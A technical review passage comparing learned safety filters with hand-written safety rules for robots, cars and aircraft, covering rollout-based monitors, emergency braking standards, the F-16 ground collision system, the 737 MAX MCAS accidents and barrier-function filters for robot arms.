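*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies robots that must guess what a nearby person will do. A standard test counts every rare wrong guess as an error of the filter, which makes the filter more cautious than it needs to be. By treating wrong guesses separately, the researchers certified a considerably more permissive filter in a simulation of a vehicle and a pedestrian. This filter also rejected fewer commands while running. The designer presumably still has to show that wrong guesses are rare.

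### Simulating each command before it runs

A rollout-based monitor checks each command by simulating it, followed by the fallback policy, instead of relying on the critic's estimate. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned adversary that attacks the simulated robot throughout. The command passes only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within the time limit without failing first. One simulation is enough in principle, because a robot that survives the worst attack would also survive any other.

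The stable stance makes the filter cautious when the simulation is short. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the simulation to 10 steps, the robot still never fell, but the filter intervened more often. A version that only checked for falls became less safe, because it allowed commands whose consequences came after the tenth step.

The next two tests ran the filter on a real four-legged robot, again with an automated policy giving the commands. In one, people tugged at the robot, and in the other, it crossed irregular ground, which its training had not included. The critic-based filter used for comparison switches to the fallback when a command's score is too low.

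| Filter | Runs without a fall, tugging | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, irregular ground | Average time over irregular ground, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rollout | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |
| Critic threshold | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |

Rollouts seem to help, although each filter had only ten runs and the tugs on the robot couldn't be exactly the same each time. But on the irregular ground, the robot took two and a half times as long with the rollout filter as in its successful runs without one.

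With the rollout, the filter's safety depends on the simulator and the adversary instead of the critic. If the adversary doesn't find the worst attack, the filter may pass a command that leads to a fall. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by training new adversaries to exploit each filter's weaknesses. Across 1,000 simulated games, the robot with the rollout filter stayed safe 84 percent of the time against random pushes, but only 3 percent against the adversary trained to defeat that filter. They conclude that the method should not be relied on alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

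That result also shows how much a failure rate depends on the test. Thousands of random pushes without a failure would be little evidence that the filter can handle a push chosen to make it fail.

Checking every possible disturbance is safer, but it blocks more actions. Nguyen and colleagues note that the filter in *ISAACS*, which simulates a whole set of possible futures, intervened about five times as often as a last-resort filter computed on a grid. The method in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which is for games between robots, also simulates the opponent's worst-case reply before it returns an action.

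### Operators who adapt to the filter

Failure rates measured in testing, such as Lin and Bansal's bound and the trial count for the quadruped, apply in use only if the robot encounters the same mix of situations. A person at the controls can change that mix, and the filter itself gives them a reason to. The moving buffer of Huriot and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, but it limits how often the critic's errors exceed the buffer, not how often the robot fails.

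Suppose a filter fails once in every 1,000 times the car reaches the edge of the safe set. Careful test drivers reach the edge once in ten drives, so they have one failure in 10,000 drives. A test of 3,000 drives would probably have no failures, and the engineers would report a failure rate below 0.1 percent per drive. If drivers later learn that the car brakes for corners by itself and start reaching the edge 20 times per drive, one drive in 50 will have a failure, even though the filter is the same.

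The racing study gives some reason to expect such changes. Oh and colleagues report that participants often tried to overtake in places where real racing discourages it. Lap times suggested over-reliance, though the result wasn't statistically significant. Both groups with a filter were fastest while it was on and slowed down once it was off, while unassisted drivers kept getting faster. The researchers also warn that the on-screen arrows may change how people drive.

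Operators may also adapt in the safe direction, by braking earlier to avoid being overruled. The old bound is then too pessimistic, which does less harm. Either way, test results best reflect later use if the participants have had time to get used to the filter. It helps to count failures per approach to the edge as well as per drive. In the example, the rate per approach stays at one in 1,000 while the rate per drive rises 200-fold. The rate per approach can still change if drivers start to arrive at the edge faster, or in places where the critic has had little training.

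## Learned filters and hand-written safety rules compared

An engineer who doesn't trust a learned critic can write the safety rule by hand. Hand-written rules already protect drivers, fighter pilots and factory workers, while learned filters have mostly been used in laboratories and simulators. The two approaches overlap, because almost every learned filter contains a hand-written rule.

### What people write and what training supplies

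| Safety layer | What people write | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A limit, and the response to crossing it | Nothing |
| Hand-derived barrier function | A formula for a set of safe states, based on the equations of motion | Nothing |
| Learned critic with a hand-written margin | The definition of failure and a measure of the distance to it | An estimate of which states can still avoid failure |
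| Learned critic with a learned margin | Labels or pictures that show what failure looks like | The margin as well as the critic |

Fixed thresholds include speed caps, geofences that keep a drone inside a mapped area, and protective stops that halt a factory robot when someone opens its gate. Another common threshold uses the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car brakes when that time falls below a set number of seconds.

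Suppose the car approaching the wall can brake at 5 m/s² and the threshold is 1.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car brakes 15 m from the wall, 5 m earlier than it has to. At 20 m/s, it brakes 30 m from the wall but needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s. Raising the threshold to 2 seconds gives the car exactly enough distance to stop from 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it then brakes at twice the distance it needs.

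A hand-derived barrier function removes this problem. For this car, the function equals the safety value, d − v²/10, so training a critic could only add errors. Learning is worthwhile for machines that have no such formula.

Even with a learned filter, people usually define failure, whether by choosing a distance to measure or by labelling pictures of spilled Skittles. A critic can't correct a bad definition. For example, the racing filter's margin doesn't count a spin as a failure if the car stays on the track and hits nobody, so the filter isn't designed to prevent one.

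### Automatic emergency braking

The most familiar hand-written safety layer is automatic braking, which brakes a car when a crash is imminent. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States.

The federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car travelling between 10 and 145 km/h to warn the driver and brake if it is about to hit a vehicle ahead. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h. The car fails a test if it makes any contact. In one test, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h and the driver never brakes. In another, it approaches at 70 to 100 km/h and the driver brakes one second after the warning.

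The regulation prescribes results and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Either a time-to-collision threshold or a learned critic could pass. Many cars already use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, so "rule-based" describes the decision to brake better than it describes the whole system.

The standard also tests for needless braking. In one test the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's braking in either test. This limit still allows noticeable braking, and two scenarios are a small sample of what can fool a sensor on a real road.

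Manufacturers are not allowed to give drivers an off switch for the system, with narrow exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. The performance requirements don't specify whether a driver can cancel a single braking event by steering or pressing the accelerator, so the manufacturer decides.

These requirements have proved hard to meet. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, announced a proposal on November 24, 2026 to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests on 2025 vehicle models showed that current systems can't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

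The low-light failures probably come more from perception than from the braking rule. Deciding when to brake for a pedestrian is easy once the car has detected one. A better safety critic would not help a car that detects the pedestrian too late.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The aircraft carries a digital map of the terrain, and its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about 5 g. When that path, allowing for some error, is about to meet the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

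Engineers wrote all of this last-resort filter by hand, including its rollout-based monitor and the recovery manoeuvre that serves as its fallback policy. It needs no learned critic because one manoeuvre works in nearly every situation the filter was built for. A race car has no such manoeuvre, since the right escape depends on the corner, the tyres and the other cars.

The designers' first aim was to do no harm, and their second was not to impede the pilot. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it was the system's purpose, because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and would want the system switched off if it kept interrupting them. The designers therefore accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes.

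In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. A closest-action filter would have had little advantage because the unconscious pilot had no intention for it to preserve.

The F-16 also shows that abrupt interventions are more acceptable when they are rare. A fighter pilot may never experience an automatic pull-up outside training. The racing filter was active for 30 percent of the session, so its smoothness mattered more to drivers.

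### The 737 MAX and the power to overrule

A hand-written safety layer can also cause an accident. MCAS, a system on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It could act against the pilot, though it wasn't a safety filter in the strict sense because it adjusted the stabilizer instead of checking the pilot's commands.

MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. The Lion Air captain used the trim switches to raise the nose more than 20 times. Each time, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupts automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. Boeing had also left the system out of the pilots' manual.

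The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. That crew flipped two cutout switches, which disabled the electric trim, and flew on to their destination. The Ethiopian crew flipped the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. An override existed on all three flights but worked on only one. For an override to work, the operator has to know about it, find it quickly and still have enough control of the machine afterwards.

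A learned filter would be no safer than a hand-written rule if a sensor failed. If the racing critic received a false speed, it would score every command as if the car were moving at that speed.

A filter doesn't necessarily need an easy override. Suppose a filter intervenes 1,000 times and is wrong once, causing one accident. An operator with an override might catch that mistake, but if they also cancel 1 percent of the correct interventions, there are about ten accidents. The override improves safety only if operators cancel correct interventions less often than the filter makes wrong ones. It also removes the guarantee that the robot stays safe whoever is driving.

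A reasonable compromise is a separate override control that the operator has to activate deliberately. Pressing the accelerator harder would be a poor override for a racing filter, because novices do that when they miss a braking point.

### BarrierIK: a hand-specified filter for a robot arm

BarrierIK is the filter that Guler and colleagues placed after the blending of commands in their March 2026 paper. They specified its safety condition entirely by hand. They represent the robot's links and the obstacles as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), for which a computer can calculate distances quickly. The barrier function h is the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. In one step, h may fall by at most

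a · h + b · h³

where a and b are positive constants. If a is 0.1 and the arm has 10 cm to spare, it may come about 1 cm closer in the next step. The cubic term loosens the limit when the arm is far from everything.

Guler and colleagues first tested the filter without an operator. The arm followed a scripted path through the openings of a shelf-like frame, and the path deliberately grazed the edges. They compared BarrierIK with a solver that ignored obstacles and one that added a penalty for coming close to them. The table gives average collisions per run over 40 runs:

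| Scene | Ignores obstacles | Penalty for closeness | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf frame | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Slowly moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

A correctly enforced barrier condition should prevent all collisions with stationary obstacles if the arm starts clear of them. BarrierIK made contacts shorter and shallower than the penalty did, but not clearly less frequent. Its solver assumes that distances change linearly over each step, meets the condition only approximately, and ignores the speed of moving obstacles. The arm's joints also moved less smoothly than with the penalty.

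In the user study, ten people wore virtual-reality headsets and used the arm to put three cubes into a basket in a cluttered scene. They tried each of the three solvers with and without an assistant that blended in its own commands, for five trials per combination. A trial failed if it reached three minutes, if there were too many collisions or if an object fell out of reach.

The success rate was about 80 percent for most combinations. With the two solvers other than BarrierIK, assistance tended to cause more collisions. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the assisted versions, but it had even fewer without assistance. The barrier filter therefore seems to have removed some of the danger that blending created, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions about collisions.

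The paper's abstract reports an overall preference for assistance with BarrierIK. That combination had the highest average rating, but no two combinations differed by a statistically significant amount. Plain remote control, with no assistance or obstacle avoidance, had the second-highest rating and was the favourite of the participants who wanted no help.

A master's thesis from the same research group, *A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions* (Sun, 2025), found more serious problems when it compared BarrierIK with three other hand-written barrier filters on a simulated arm. On scripted paths, BarrierIK let the arm enter obstacles by 4 to 7 cm in a narrow passage and 12 to 14 cm in a shelf, while the other filters kept it 2 to 5 cm clear. One of those filters was Sun's own design, but the other two did about as well, so the result doesn't depend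 on Sun having tuned that design carefully.

Sun attributes the difference to BarrierIK choosing the next joint positions directly, whereas the other filters limit joint speeds. All four designs rest on the same theory of barrier functions. A proof about the formula doesn't automatically cover the software that solves it, just as a proof about an exact safety value doesn't automatically cover a critic trained to approximate it.

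### How much a hand-derived formula gives away

A barrier function can also be correct and far too cautious. Oh and colleagues measured this in 2026 on a simulated pendulum that stands upright and has to stay within 60° of vertical. A motor can push it back with a limited force, and a disturbance can push it either way. They compared a learned critic with two hand-written barrier functions, where θ is the angle in radians and ω the angular speed in radians per second:

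- The heuristic barrier is 1 − 16θ² − 8θω − 4ω².
- The analytic barrier is cos θ − 0.5 − 0.516ω².

At rest, ω is zero. The heuristic barrier then reaches zero at θ = 0.25 radians, or about 14°, although failure begins at 60°. The analytic barrier allows the full 60° at rest but much less speed than the motor could handle. The equations of motion give the exact limits for comparison:

| | Tilt allowed at rest | Speed allowed when upright | Share of the safe set |
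|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic barrier | 14° | 29° per second | 4% |
| Analytic barrier | 60° | 56° per second | 25% |
| Exact safe set | 60° | 174° per second | 100% |

The analytic barrier is cautious because one constant, 0.516, has to work at every angle. At 60°, gravity and the disturbance use up most of the motor's strength, so the motor can slow the pendulum by only 0.84 rad/s², compared with about 9 rad/s² near vertical. The constant has to be strict enough for 60°, which leaves most of the motor's strength unused at other angles.

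The learned critic nearly recovered the exact safe set, which the researchers had computed on a grid. Someone balancing the pendulum by hand would therefore get far fewer needless corrections. But an automatic controller gave the commands in this test, so it measures how much freedom each filter leaves, not how the filters feel to a person.

All three filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs each, starting near the edge of the filter's own set and facing the worst disturbance the researchers could compute. The learned filter had the harder task, because its runs could start at much higher speeds. The heuristic barrier passed even though its proof doesn't apply here, because the earlier work it comes from set no limit on the motor's force.

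The comparison is somewhat unfair to hand-written rules. An engineer could recover the lost space by adding up the braking available at each angle, which gives the exact limit for this pendulum and can be done by hand. This method isn't available for the simulated four-legged robot in the same paper, which has 36 state variables. The pendulum shows that a critic can match an exact answer where one exists, but readers have to take it partly on trust that the same training works for systems without one.

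### Inspection and certification

An inspector can read a hand-written rule. For example, a factory robot that works near people without a fence has to stop before anyone reaches it. The required distance is the sum of how far a person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and allowances for measurement error. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot takes 0.5 s to react and stop, moving 0.3 m in that time, the distance is 1.6 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1 m before the allowances. Anyone can check each number with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

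Inspectors can check a learned critic only by testing its behavior, because it has no written rules for them to read. The racing critic encodes braking distances in thousands of network weights, none of which corresponds to a distance or a speed.

People can miss a mistake in a safety rule even when they can read the rule. MCAS used one sensor and reactivated after five seconds, and both facts were discoverable before the crashes. Readability helped more after the crashes, when Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to counter it. To correct a learned filter, engineers would have to retrain the network and check that it hadn't become worse elsewhere.

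The current safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, is built around safety functions that engineers can specify one by one, such as a protective stop or a speed limit. Each function must reach a stated level of reliability. At performance level d, a common requirement, dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours.

That number mainly covers hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. For software, the underlying rules require a disciplined process of specifying, writing and testing, which suits neural networks badly. The critic can give a dangerous command a positive score even when the computer runs the program exactly as written. Because no hardware has failed, the calculation doesn't include this error.

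Testing can't easily establish that a learned filter is reliable. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years of continuous operation. Oh and colleagues suggest using statistical checks and simulated rollouts to certify a learned critic after training. These methods can support only much weaker claims about the failure rate, and only for the conditions in the simulator.

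Standards based on test results are more open to learned filters. The US braking standard would accept any method that avoids contact. The regulator can choose any test speed within the published ranges, which makes it harder to pass with a system that works only at certain speeds. But a car can pass all these tests in dry, clear weather even if its critic is badly wrong in the rain.

### Changing the rule, and conditions nobody planned for

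Small changes are easy in both approaches. An engineer can raise a speed cap, widen the margin in BarrierIK or make a critic's threshold stricter by editing one number. Regulators also revise their rules by editing text. For example, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in one of the pedestrian scenarios.

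Extending a learned filter to cover a new kind of failure takes more work. If the racing team decided that spinning counts as failure, they would have to add it to the margin and train the filter again, and the first training run took more than three weeks. For a simple machine, writing another rule by hand would be quicker.

Hand-written rules can conflict, however, even when each is sensible. For example, one rule might require a car to brake at 3 m/s² or more for an obstacle ahead, while another limits braking to 2 m/s² because a truck is close behind. No action satisfies both. Sun's controller handles such conflicts by allowing small violations but penalizing them. The penalty for violating a safety condition is at least 50 times the penalty for neglecting the assistance goal, so the controller gives up assistance first. A critic trained on the smaller of the distances to the obstacle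 and the truck can learn to slow the car earlier, before the conflict arises, if its training included trucks close behind.

Neither approach is reliable in conditions that its designers left out. On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the hand-derived rule acts too late, just as a dry-road critic would. But the rule's error is easy to calculate as v²/40, or 10 m at 20 m/s, so an engineer can decide in advance how much distance to add. A critic's error in an unfamiliar state could be any size and in either direction.

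The US braking standard requires the car to check continuously for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver when it can no longer meet the standard. Learned filters need an equivalent, and measuring the world model's errors or the disagreement between networks is a start. This check is harder to build because a network can be unreliable even when every sensor works.

### Computing cost and explanations

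Hand-written rules need no training, but they aren't always faster to run. BarrierIK managed about 98 updates a second on an ordinary processor. In Sun's user study, the other barrier filters ran at roughly 20 to 50 updates a second because they had to solve a larger problem at each step. The racing filter ran at a similar rate, 30 updates a second, but used a graphics card.

Operators noticed the difference in Sun's study, though it had only four participants. They consistently complained that the slowest filter was "not following the hand", and they had to hold still and wait for the arm to catch up. BarrierIK felt the most responsive, but most participants ranked it near the bottom, partly because it demanded so much attention in tight spaces, where operators have to avoid obstacles themselves if the filter fails to keep the arm clear.

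Simple rules are also easier to explain while the machine is running. A display can show the driver that the car is braking because a collision is 1.2 seconds away. The US standard requires a sound and a red symbol to warn of an imminent crash, although the warning may come too late to do more than explain the sudden braking.

The racing filter's arrows showed drivers what it had changed but not why. If the critic used a hand-written margin, the software could partly explain a change by simulating the driver's command, finding the smallest margin on the predicted path, and displaying whether it was the distance to the track's edge or to another car. With a margin learned from images, even this partial explanation is difficult, because the number doesn't measure anything a person could name.

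### When to use each, and how to combine them

Hand-written rules make the most sense when the danger is simple and excess caution does little harm. A factory robot that stops too early, for example, loses only a few seconds. The rule that stops it is inexpensive, easy to check, and already covered by a standard. Replacing it with a neural network would give up these advantages for a small gain in productivity.

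Learned filters are easier to justify than hand-written rules when caution would defeat the machine's purpose. A racing driver confined to a quarter of the safe set, for example, could barely race. Stopping can also be unsafe. A bolted-down arm can freeze, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Such machines need a fallback policy that keeps them moving, which is hard to write by hand unless a single manoeuvre works in almost every situation, as it does for the F-16.

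Many machines could use both, for example by putting a hand-written limit around a learned filter. If a delivery robot can't exceed 1.5 m/s, a mistake by the critic leads to a bump rather than a serious injury. An inspector can also verify the speed cap separately from the critic.

A hand-written rule applied after a learned filter can make the filter's action unsafe. Suppose the filter swerves around a stalled car, and a rule that limits steering at high speed then cuts the swerve in half. The vehicle hits the stalled car, although both layers worked as designed, because the filter's critic never scored the reduced swerve. Training the critic in a simulator with the steering limit switched on would solve this, since the critic would then learn the effects of the limited steering.

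Another arrangement uses the hand-derived barrier wherever it applies and the critic only beyond it. For the pendulum, any command that keeps the state inside the barrier's set is provably safe, whatever the critic's score. That set covers a quarter of all safe states, so an operator who wants to use the rest has to rely on the critic. The designer can decide who may do so, for example by keeping novices inside the proven region and letting experts who accept the risk go beyond it.

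Nobody has tested whether operators would notice the difference between a learned filter and a hand-written one. Both filters in the racing study used the same learned critic. Guler and colleagues compared only hand-written designs, as did Sun. In a direct comparison, the same people would operate the same machine under the same intervention rule, once with a good hand-derived barrier and once with a learned critic. The machine would have to be simple enough for the barrier to be valid, but complicated enough that the barrier's caution interferes with the operator.
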